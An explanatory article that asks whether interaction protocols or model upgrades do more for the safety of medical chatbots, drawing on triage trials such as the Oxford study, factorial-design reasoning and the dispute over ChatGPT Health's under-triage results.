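# Interaction protocol or model: which does more for the safety of deployed AI?

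## What is an interaction protocol, and how can it be compared with a model?

People now consult AI systems before many important decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or sign a contract. Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The decision depends partly on the model and partly on the interaction protocol, which is the rules and interface that determine how a person and an AI system exchange information and reach a decision, with the model held constant. The question is which of the two does more for deployed safety, meaning how rarely a system in actual use leads to harmful decisions or outcomes, rather than how it scores when tested alone.

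### One decision and its parts

A 45-year-old man gets a bad headache while lifting boxes. He tells a chatbot that he has an awful headache and asks which painkiller to take. On its *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page, the NHS (Britain's public health service) advises calling 999 for a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away, because it can mean bleeding on the brain. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, wants doctors to establish how quickly such a headache came on and peaked. A "thunderclap" headache typically peaks within one to five minutes. Most people who have one do not have a bleed, but NICE still wants every suspected case sent to an emergency department at once.

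The man's message doesn't say how quickly his symptoms began. The protocol largely determines whether the chatbot gets that information, and the model determines whether the chatbot then links it to a possible bleed. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that chatbots tend to answer immediately instead of taking a history first. A rule requiring the chatbot to ask about onset before giving advice would change that. The protocol also determines whether the warning appears in the first line or below six paragraphs on ibuprofen, and whether the app offers to connect him to a nurse. Even then, he may decide to sleep it off instead of acting on the warning.

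Trained staff on emergency lines face the same gap. *Symptoms presented during emergency telephone calls for patients with spontaneous subarachnoid haemorrhage* (Sonne, Egholm and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings of 224 Copenhagen calls about patients who turned out to have this kind of bleed. For 29.7% of the conscious patients, nobody on the call reported a headache, though the recordings cannot show how many of them had one and never mentioned it. Dispatchers sent an ambulance with lights and sirens to 78.6% of all the patients. Of the other 48, 29 had a severe headache that the caller reported, so reporting the symptom was not always enough to get that response.

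### The forms a protocol takes

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) formalizes the idea. Problems arrive one at a time. The person and the AI exchange messages over several rounds, each also proposes a set of candidate answers, and the person chooses when to stop. The language model that writes the AI's messages can be held fixed. Designers still have many choices to make, and *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) lists several: who takes the initiative, when the two sides communicate, and what content they exchange and in what format.

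Four forms of interaction protocol recur in the evidence. The first, a forced question sequence, is a fixed or branching set of questions that a person must answer before the system gives advice. One example is NHS 111 online, a triage service in England. The NHS says users answer questions about their main symptom and learn what help they need, but do not get a diagnosis. The NHS 111 telephone service uses the same system. According to the *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* page from the RCGP, the professional body of British family doctors, the system supports over 15 million calls a year, and call handlers without clinical training assess life-threatening problems first.

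A checklist is a list of items that someone must verify before deciding. Doctors have one for this kind of headache, called the Ottawa rule. It says that an alert patient whose new severe headache peaked within an hour needs investigation if any of six things is true: age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed loss of consciousness, onset during exertion, a thunderclap onset, or limited neck movement. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department with sudden onset severe headache* (Walton, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) pooled eight studies of the rule. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it flags, was 99.5%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a bleed whom it clears, was only 24%, so doctors who followed this protocol strictly would send the other 76% for further tests.

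A decision aid sets out the options, their likely outcomes and the considerations relevant to the choice. For the man with the headache, it might list calling 999, ringing a nurse and waiting at home, and show what each would mean if he did have a bleed. A handoff rule sets when a case passes between an AI and a person, or between two people. Examples are NICE's instruction to refer suspected cases immediately and an arrangement for clinicians to take over difficult calls from call handlers. In education, protocols often take the form of a scaffold, which shows the steps or components of a task to guide how a person works with the AI. Real services combine these forms.

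### Where the boundary blurs

Companies usually place instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, where the user can't see them. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to ask when a headache began before discussing it. To the user, this is a fixed rule of the service, but a tester who sends the finished product a thousand headache messages will credit the model with asking good questions.

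Training also makes the protocol harder to separate from the model, since developers can train a model to ask questions unprompted. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants mostly ignored a prototype health assistant's clarifying questions, in large part because the questions appeared at varying places in long replies. Developers might restore engagement by changing the model, with further training to ask in a consistent format, or by changing the protocol, with an interface that highlights the questions.

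A workable way to separate protocol from model is by the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A change that leaves the weights the same, such as a new system prompt, is a change of protocol. A model upgrade replaces the underlying model with a more capable or better trained one and keeps the protocol constant. By this convention, a model that has learned to take a patient's history counts as an upgrade, even though a protocol can do the same job with a sequence of questions. Some of what designers learned from protocols will therefore appear in the statistics as progress in models.

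Experimenters can avoid the problem by controlling the answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) assigned participants either to an assistant that asked clarifying questions before it responded or to one that responded straight away. Each participant in both groups got one sound response and two with a planted mistake, so a difference between the groups could not come from one assistant making more errors.

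### Three strengths of the claim

"The protocol matters more than the model" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weak claim is that, with the same model, one protocol, or way of organising the exchange, leads to safer decisions than another. A randomised trial that fixes the model and varies the protocol can establish this for a given task.

The comparative claim is that changing the protocol now improves safety more than upgrading the model does. Testing this requires estimates of both effects on the same task, with similar people and the same measure. The estimates must also be recent, because a trial that used a model from 2023 is poor evidence about an upgrade in 2026.

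The spending claim is that AI companies should therefore move effort from models to protocols. This does not follow from the comparative claim alone. One would also need to know what each kind of work costs, what an extra million dollars would achieve in each, whether the protocol's benefit will last after the next model is released, and how much of the harm occurs in settings no protocol covers.

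Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, made an early version of the comparative claim when he observed that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine, and could also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, looked for the same pattern in radiology. They had 12 radiologists read 427 knee scans, dropped the best and the worst reader, and combined the remaining judgements with those of an AI model under eight simulated protocols. Simple majority voting, which used a second radiologist's judgement only when the first radiologist and the AI disagreed, averaged 87.66% accuracy, against 84.54% for a stronger AI model working alone. The least accurate protocol, with the same radiologists and AI, averaged 81.29%.

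The choice of protocol changed accuracy by about six percentage points, while the two AI models differed by under three. This supports the weak claim well. It is only suggestive for the comparative claim, because the groups included radiologists while the stronger AI worked without them, and the researchers did not test the stronger AI within the protocols. Accuracy also doesn't show that the stronger AI caught 94.76% of the abnormal knees while the majority-vote groups caught only 82.96%, a difference that would matter to a patient.

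### The two-by-two trial

The ideal test would randomise each participant to one of four groups: the old model with open chat, the old model with a structured protocol, the new model with open chat, or the new model with the structured protocol. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces its theory to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, statisticians who worked on agricultural experiments. Fisher argued that a series of single-factor experiments cannot show how the factors combine. The design also uses participants efficiently, since each one contributes to the estimates of both the model's effect and the protocol's.

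In all four groups here, a person uses the AI (assisted). Adding two more conditions, unaided (a person without the AI) and model alone (the AI answering by itself), makes the result easier to interpret. In an Oxford trial of public medical advice, people did worse with the chatbot than the chatbot did alone, which nobody would notice without these conditions.

The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of people with a dangerous headache who decide to seek emergency care.

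| | Open chat | Structured protocol | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| New model | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| Effect of the upgrade | +15 points | +5 points | |

The protocol has a smaller effect with the new model because, in this example, the new model already asks about onset in many open chats. In Yates's notation, (1) is the result with neither change, *a* the result with the upgrade only, *b* the result with the protocol only, and *ab* the result with both. The protocol's effect is *b* − (1) = 20 without the upgrade and *ab* − *a* = 10 with it. The average of these, 15, is its main effect. The upgrade's main effect is the average of 15 and 5, which is 10. The interaction is half the difference between the protocol's two effects, ½(10 − 20) = −5. A negative value means that each change has a smaller effect when the other is present,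 and zero would mean that the two effects add up.

The protocol's share of the total 25-point gain depends on which change is counted first, even though the facts are the same. The protocol accounts for 20 points (80%) if it is counted first, but only 10 points (40%) if the upgrade is. Crediting each change with what it achieves on its own gives 80% to the protocol and 60% to the upgrade, which adds up to 140%. The same problem arises in epidemiology. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that the fractions of a disease attributed to single causes usually sum to more than 100%, because removing any one of several causes could have prevented the same case.

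The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, illustrates the problem with bricklaying. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not measure either man's contribution. Averaging does not produce a valid share either. Lewontin objects that such averages depend on the mix of conditions in the sample. Here the main effect of 15 points describes an even mix of old and new models, whereas a company that has already shipped the new model would gain 10 points.

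Assigning each cause a share of the total effect does make sense when the effects add. Walwyn and colleagues cite the ISIS-2 trial, which gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The benefits of the two drugs appeared largely independent.

Even when the protocol and the model interact, we can tell which does more by changing one at a time and comparing the old model with the structured protocol (80%) against the new model in open chat (75%). The 5-point gap equals the difference between the main effects because the interaction cancels out. The answer still depends on how large a step counts as "an upgrade", and a better new model could reverse the order.

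*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured all four combinations of old and new models with old and new prompts, although it studied image generation and used participants' own prompts in place of a protocol. Its 1,893 participants tried to reproduce a target image with DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and the researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other model too. People with the newer model scored 0.0164 higher on a similarity scale. Running the old prompts on the new model raised scores by 0.0084, so the researchers credited 51% of the improvement to the model and the rest to better prompts. But running the new prompts on the old model made no significant difference (0.0020), so changing the prompts before the model would credit nearly all of the improvement to the model.

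In that experiment the interaction was the opposite of the one in the invented table, since better prompts helped only with a model able to use them. Protocols could likewise become more valuable as models improve, or less. A trial to find out which would need many participants because, by Yates's calculation, the standard error of a protocol's effect on one particular model is about 1.4 times that of its main effect.

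### Measures of effect

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In the invented table, right decisions under the old model rise from 60% to 80%, which is 20 points. The remaining people all under-triaged, meaning they judged a medical case to be less urgent than it was. Under-triage falls from 40% to 20%, a relative reduction of 50%. A fall from 2% to 1% is also a relative reduction of 50%, but it prevents the mistake for 1 person in 100 rather than 20 in 100.

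A standardised effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If students average 74 with a tool and 70 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4. Researchers can use it to roughly compare trials that use different scales, but the same four-mark gain produces a larger effect size in a group whose scores are closer together.

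Whether there is an interaction can depend on the measure. If the new model had reached 87.5% with the structured protocol, the protocol would have halved under-triage with both models, so there would be no interaction in relative terms. There would still be one in percentage points, because the gain would have been 20 points with one model and 12.5 with the other.

### Better decisions and better outcomes

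The invented table counts decisions, and a better decision may not lead to a better outcome. NICE links early treatment of a bleed to less death and disability, so getting to hospital matters a great deal for the few people who have one. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 people with sudden severe headaches consult a chatbot and 50 of them have a bleed. A protocol that raises the share who seek emergency care by 20 percentage points, both among people with a bleed and among those without, sends 10 more people with a bleed to hospital, along with 190 who have none. Some of the 10 would have gone a few hours later anyway. A trial that counted deaths would need a very large number of users to show any difference, which is one reason to measure decisions.

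Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build the distinction into their mathematics by letting the algorithm affect the patient only through what the clinician decides. A trial can therefore find no effect on patients even when the advice is good, because the tool may have delivered it in an unhelpful way. They also stress that people change as they use a tool. Some develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what the machine did not flag, while others tire of alerts and stop reading them. An effect measured in a single session may therefore be a poor guide to the same protocol after a year of daily use, yet only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with such changes.

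## Why do people do worse with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone?

The main evidence that a capable model can leave its users no better off comes from a trial at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home and decide what to do. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E (the hospital emergency department) and an ambulance. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, revising them until they agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, which could be caused by the same kind of bleed that threatened the man lifting boxes.

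The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different LLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each did this for up to two scenarios, until every group had given 600 answers. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times. People took part between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

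| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

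On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while the people using them did so in barely a third. The control group's odds of naming one (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to a little under half of its answers. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right action. Across the trial, 43.0% of those choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

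On their project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots. That conclusion is fair for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no detectable difference to people's decisions about where to go for care, which matter more for safety.

The main source of error also differed between the two tasks. When identifying conditions, the models alone missed about 5% of cases, and people using them missed roughly 60 percentage points more. When choosing actions, the models alone were wrong 43.7% of the time, and people using them did at least 12 points worse on average, though the drop for Llama 3 was too small to be statistically significant. Even an interface that conveyed the models' advice perfectly would have left more than 40% of choices wrong by the doctors' standard. That standard is strict, since choosing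 A&E when the doctors chose an ambulance counts as an error. Even so, the models' own error rate on actions (fourth row of the table) is a reason not to cite this trial as proof that the model is good enough and only the interaction needs fixing.

### Where the right answer disappeared

The second row of the table splits the loss of relevant conditions into two steps. With GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition is named falls 29 points, from 94.7% for the model alone to 65.7% in the chat, and then at least another 31 points in the user's final answer. The losses are about 32 points at each step with Llama 3, and under 18 and then nearly 39 with Command R+. Users may have passed over more correct suggestions than the second loss implies, because some will have named a relevant condition that they thought of themselves.

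Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to see why the first loss happens. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One person seems to have withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

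The models caused some of the trouble. In two chats, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied details. In two others, the response focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two users described symptoms of the brain bleed in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

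The second loss seems to have happened because users had no good way to tell the chatbot's right suggestions from its wrong ones, rather than because they ignored good advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well. Two users explained their choices by treating the model as if it were a person, and one of them said it had seemed confident.

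Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone, but relevant conditions came up most often in its chats with users. That lead is uncertain because the margins of error (about six points each way) overlap. Command R+ users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The models did not rank the same with users as they did alone, and more correct suggestions in the chats did not lead to more correct answers from users.

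An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* called the comparison with the model alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. This is partly right, since the models alone received a complete account of the case written by doctors, which a worried person at home doesn't have. The 94.9% therefore measures how well the model does with a good history, not a level that users could have reached, and the first loss is roughly the difference a good history makes.

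### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models with cheaper methods than recruiting hundreds of people. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these methods would have predicted their results.

The researchers first tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. Their scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and users sometimes scored below 20% where the model had scored above 80%. More important for anyone choosing a model, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. Harvard Medical School had earlier described a related gap, in which models diagnosed well from exam-style questions but struggled with conversational notes.

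The second method replaced each participant with another LLM, which received the scenario, chatted with the assistant and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one. Their scores for each scenario only weakly predicted how often people chose the right action, and didn't predict how often people named a relevant condition. An LLM playing a patient presumably describes symptoms in an orderly way and reads the whole reply. A company that tuned its protocol on such patients could easily fix problems that people don't have.

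### From a located failure to a cure

The trial compared models with each other and chatbots with ordinary sources, but it did not compare protocols. All three chatbot groups used open chat, and no group had to answer a set of questions first, saw a ranked list of options, or had a nurse to turn to. So the trial shows that the failure occurs in the exchange between person and model, but not how to fix it.

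Several remedies fit the evidence. If users leave out symptoms, a required series of questions could collect them, as symptom-checker apps already try to do. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences told heise online that a medical chatbot should take a structured history for this reason. If users can't choose among suggestions, the interface could lead with one recommended action. But a better model might also fix both problems by asking for the missing facts unprompted and suggesting fewer wrong conditions. The contradictory advice about the bleed is hardest to blame on the protocol, because the messages were so similar. Bean and colleagues expect that models will have to become more consistent before the public can rely on them.

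The trial offers one small comparison of models under a fixed protocol. Alone, the three models differed by 16 points in choosing the right action, but there was no measurable difference between people using any of them and people using a search engine. Within that range, then, a stronger model gave people no measurable benefit in open chat. This counts in favour of the comparative claim, though it rests on three models from 2024, and the gap between any of them and a 2026 model is probably far wider than 16 points.

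Bean and colleagues say that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that nobody knows whether users would do better as a result. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the trial, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with a 2026 model and a comparison group.

The closest study is a completed Chinese trial (NCT07250516). Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults, about five times as many as the Oxford trial. Each participant read one of 48 brief written cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then consulted either DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, or a search engine, and answered again. Asking twice improves on the Oxford design because it separates what people already believed from what the tool changed.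 The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 experienced physicians on the same cases.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran the trial between April and July 2025 but does not appear to have published results. The researchers exclude people who finished implausibly fast, using a cut-off of 180 seconds in the search group and 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. Chatting may take longer, but the different cut-offs could also remove careless people from the DeepSeek group while keeping them in the search group, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. The trial also has no structured-protocol group, so it can show whether the gap persists with a 2025 model but not whether a protocol closes it.

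At least one small study has tested a newer system with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians supervised all the conversations. They never had to end one early under the study's safety rules, but they corrected or supplemented up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. It doesn't show whether the patients did better than they would have with a search engine, or how the chatbot would have done without supervision.

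### The stage before there is a case

Much of the first loss happens before there is anything a doctor would recognise as a case. A patient has a vague worry, often with an innocent explanation attached, and somebody has to turn it into a description that medicine can use. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between the two the preformulation gap. They argue that most medical tests of LLMs start after that gap has been crossed. When a vignette gives the patient's age, the time of onset and the relevant history, the interviewer's work is already done, so a high score on it can't support a claim about first contact. They cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history alone agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

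To show the gap, the researchers wrote four cases that begin the way people type. One opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next messages the patient mentions thirst, then a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, then odd breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The researchers gave the scripts to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with no instructions and then with a short system prompt, which changed the protocol while keeping the models the same. The prompt instructed each model to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, challenge risky plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

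In 9 of 12 runs without the prompt, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This happened in none of the 12 runs with the prompt. All 12 first replies with the prompt asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, compared with 8 of 12 without it. When the patient opened with "chest hurt", though, all three models asked questions and listed warning signs even without the prompt. The unprompted models gave advice too early mainly when the patient's account sounded harmless.

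A fixed script, however, reveals the important fact on schedule whether or not the model asks for it. So the researchers also ran two of the cases with an LLM playing a patient who disclosed only what the assistant asked about. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the prompt and in none of the three with it. The prompted models asked more questions and asked them earlier, but none of those questions revealed the diabetes in time. In the other case, about a sore calf, all six runs uncovered the long car ride that raised the risk of a blood clot.

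These results can't be used to estimate rates, because each model ran each case only once per condition, there was no human comparison, and the second experiment used a simulated patient of the kind that failed to predict how people behaved in the Oxford study. The models also usually gave cautious advice once the facts came out. The study does show that a general instruction to ask first can appear completely successful on one measure and have no effect on another. A sequence with a compulsory question about diabetes would have avoided that problem, at least for patients who know they have diabetes.

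A larger benchmark suggests that the weakness is widespread. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models a patient's story in instalments. After each instalment, another LLM classified the model's reply as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or urging immediate care. The main measure runs to 100 and averages performance over the four actions, so a model can't do well by always picking the most common one. Without instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. With a one-sentence instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, 10 of the 11 improved and the range rose to between 46.9 and 63.4. This change to the protocol raised the bottom of the range by about 16 points and the top by 13, slightly less than the gap between the best and worst models, which was about 19 points without the instruction and 17 with it.

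Even then, when the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the prompted replies did so, and the rest gave advice too soon. The prompt never told the models to ask questions, and its request to be action-oriented may well have discouraged them from asking. The result is therefore better evidence of how little a generic protocol fixes than of what a purpose-built one could achieve.

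### A test's format is also a protocol

A tester who sends a model a vignette also sets the interaction protocol, by deciding who speaks, what they may say and what form the answer must take. If protocols affect how well users do, they should affect test scores too. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, the consumer health product OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much protocols can change those scores.

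*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product on 60 vignettes, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. In the result that drew headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies, sending patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department immediately. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights (2026), it described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

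OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues did not reflect how people typically use the product. But one of the journal's referees had called the design rigorous in the peer review file. The referee thought the under-triage probably reflected the training data, which would make it a fault of the model.

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in March 2026, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, that these rules had produced much of the failure. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested five general models on 17 scenarios of their own, once in the exam style and once as messages a patient might type, with a free-text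 reply.

| Model | Exam style | Patient style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | +4.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | +14.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | +10.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | +3.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | −0.6 points |
| All five | 63.6% | 70.1% | +6.4 points |

The title of that version is hard to reconcile with the table. Changing the format moved the average by 6.4 points, while the best and worst models were 15.9 points apart in the exam style and 5.6 points apart in the patient style. So the choice of model mattered more than the format in the exam style and about as much in the patient style. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus fourth in the exam style and first in the patient style.

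One of their experiments used a single asthma case and varied only the answer format. When asked to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When allowed to answer in free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Both Claude models were right in all 25 runs with either format. A tester who used only letters would have concluded that only the choice of model mattered, while one who used only free text would have seen no difference between models. The two-by-two design is meant to detect this interaction between model and answer format.

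The revised paper is more careful, and its results support a different conclusion. This time, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the vignettes and prompts that Ramaswamy's team had released, tested six models, and had a physician check that the patient-style rewrites kept every fact. Their results also form a two-by-two table.

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
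| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

In March, natural conversation had seemed to solve the problem. Here it scored lowest, 3.1 points below the exact original prompt, and natural messages that required a letter as the answer scored highest. The form of the answer made almost no difference with the original wording. With the patient's wording, requiring a letter raised scores by 5.7 points on average, and by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six models.

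Differences on the emergency cases were much larger. The original 51.6% comes from four vignettes, two of ketoacidosis and two of asthma, and 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers concerned asthma. On those four, the six models under-triaged 16.7% of the time with the original prompt, 20.8% with a natural message and a forced letter, and 50.0% with a natural message and a free-text answer. But a typical free-text reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results named the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them. The two LLM judges had to put such advice into one category and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". The physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 safe, and disagreed with the official answer on the asthma cases.

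A person may not act safely on that advice. Of the free-text replies in the revised study, 60% made going to hospital conditional on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test stopped before the patient could answer, as they could in a real chat. But a patient could also close the app after reading "get seen today", and the Oxford participants were poor at picking the right item out of a longer reply. A product that had to display one recommended action would impose the same forced choice on the model in real use.

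This is why the title changed from "not model capability" to "not only model capability". The researchers collected a fresh answer in each format, so a difference between formats could mean that the model gave different advice, that the scoring treated the same advice differently, or both. Their design shows that the measured failure rate depends on the format, but not that the format rather than the model caused the failures. The March comparison also removed the system prompt and the forced letter together and used LLM-generated scenarios, so it was unclear what produced the 6.4 points.

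Models still differ when the format stays the same. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put patient-style respiratory questions to three newer models in the same way. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among the high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The gap is big enough that a company choosing a model for a health service could not ignore it, though these are rival products, so it is not the effect of an upgrade.

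Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the field, including their own work, most needs a test in which the model may ask questions and receives answers that the researchers scripted in advance. Every model would then face the same patient, rather than one improvised by an LLM, and a model that didn't ask about insulin would not receive that information. The test would still leave out the second loss in the Oxford trial, which occurred after the right answer was on the screen.

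## Do fixed question sequences beat open conversation?

Symptom checkers are the most familiar example of a forced question sequence, and millions of people used them before chatbots arrived.

### How a symptom checker works

The user enters a complaint, such as a headache, and basic facts such as age and sex. The app lists the conditions that could explain the complaint. It then asks a question whose answer would help distinguish between them, re-ranks the list based on the answer, and repeats. It stops when more questions would change the ranking little or when an answer points to an emergency. Simpler apps follow a fixed tree, in which each answer leads to a set next question.

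A question is useful when people who have a condition tend to answer it differently from people who don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 people who enter "headache" have a bleed on the brain, and the app asks whether the pain peaked within minutes. If 9 of those 10 say yes, along with 30 of the other 990, then 9 of the 39 people who say yes have a bleed (23%), compared with 1 of the 961 who say no. Asking whether the pain is severe would be much less useful. If 9 of the 10 and 700 of the 990 said yes, a yes would raise the chance of a bleed only from 1% to 1.3%.

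Advice on urgency is a separate step, because the most likely condition is not always the most serious. Even at 23%, a bleed is less likely than something harmless, but the app should still send the person to hospital. Ada, a symptom checker from Ada Health, gives a probability for each likely condition and places the whole case on one of eight urgency levels, from self-care to calling an ambulance (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, *From Advice to Action*, 2026).

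In open chat, the user decides what to mention. If the man who was lifting boxes doesn't say how fast his headache came on, nothing in the chat shows whether it came on slowly or he just didn't think to mention it. With a question sequence, he would answer yes, no or "don't know" to a question about it. But a sequence covers only what its designers included, and it usually depends on the user picking the right complaint at the start.

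That first choice can be hard. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* that a patient who reports feeling dizzy may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness. They also cite an analysis of 302 consultations in which patients gave longer descriptions and reported more symptoms when asked a general opening question than when asked to confirm a problem already named. An open first question followed by required ones might therefore collect more information than either format alone.

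### Ada's advice against ChatGPT's

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from the Technical University of Berlin that at first appears to clearly favor the symptom checker Ada over ChatGPT. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 case descriptions, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and chose again.

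| Right choice for the case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada's advice raised accuracy by 11.3 points, while ChatGPT's made no difference overall. The emergency row matters most for safety, and both groups improved there by a similar amount. Neither rise was statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, and the Ada group made 34 more right choices after seeing the advice, 29 of them in cases that people could treat at home. The benefit was mostly fewer unnecessary visits to the doctor, which saves appointments but prevents little harm.

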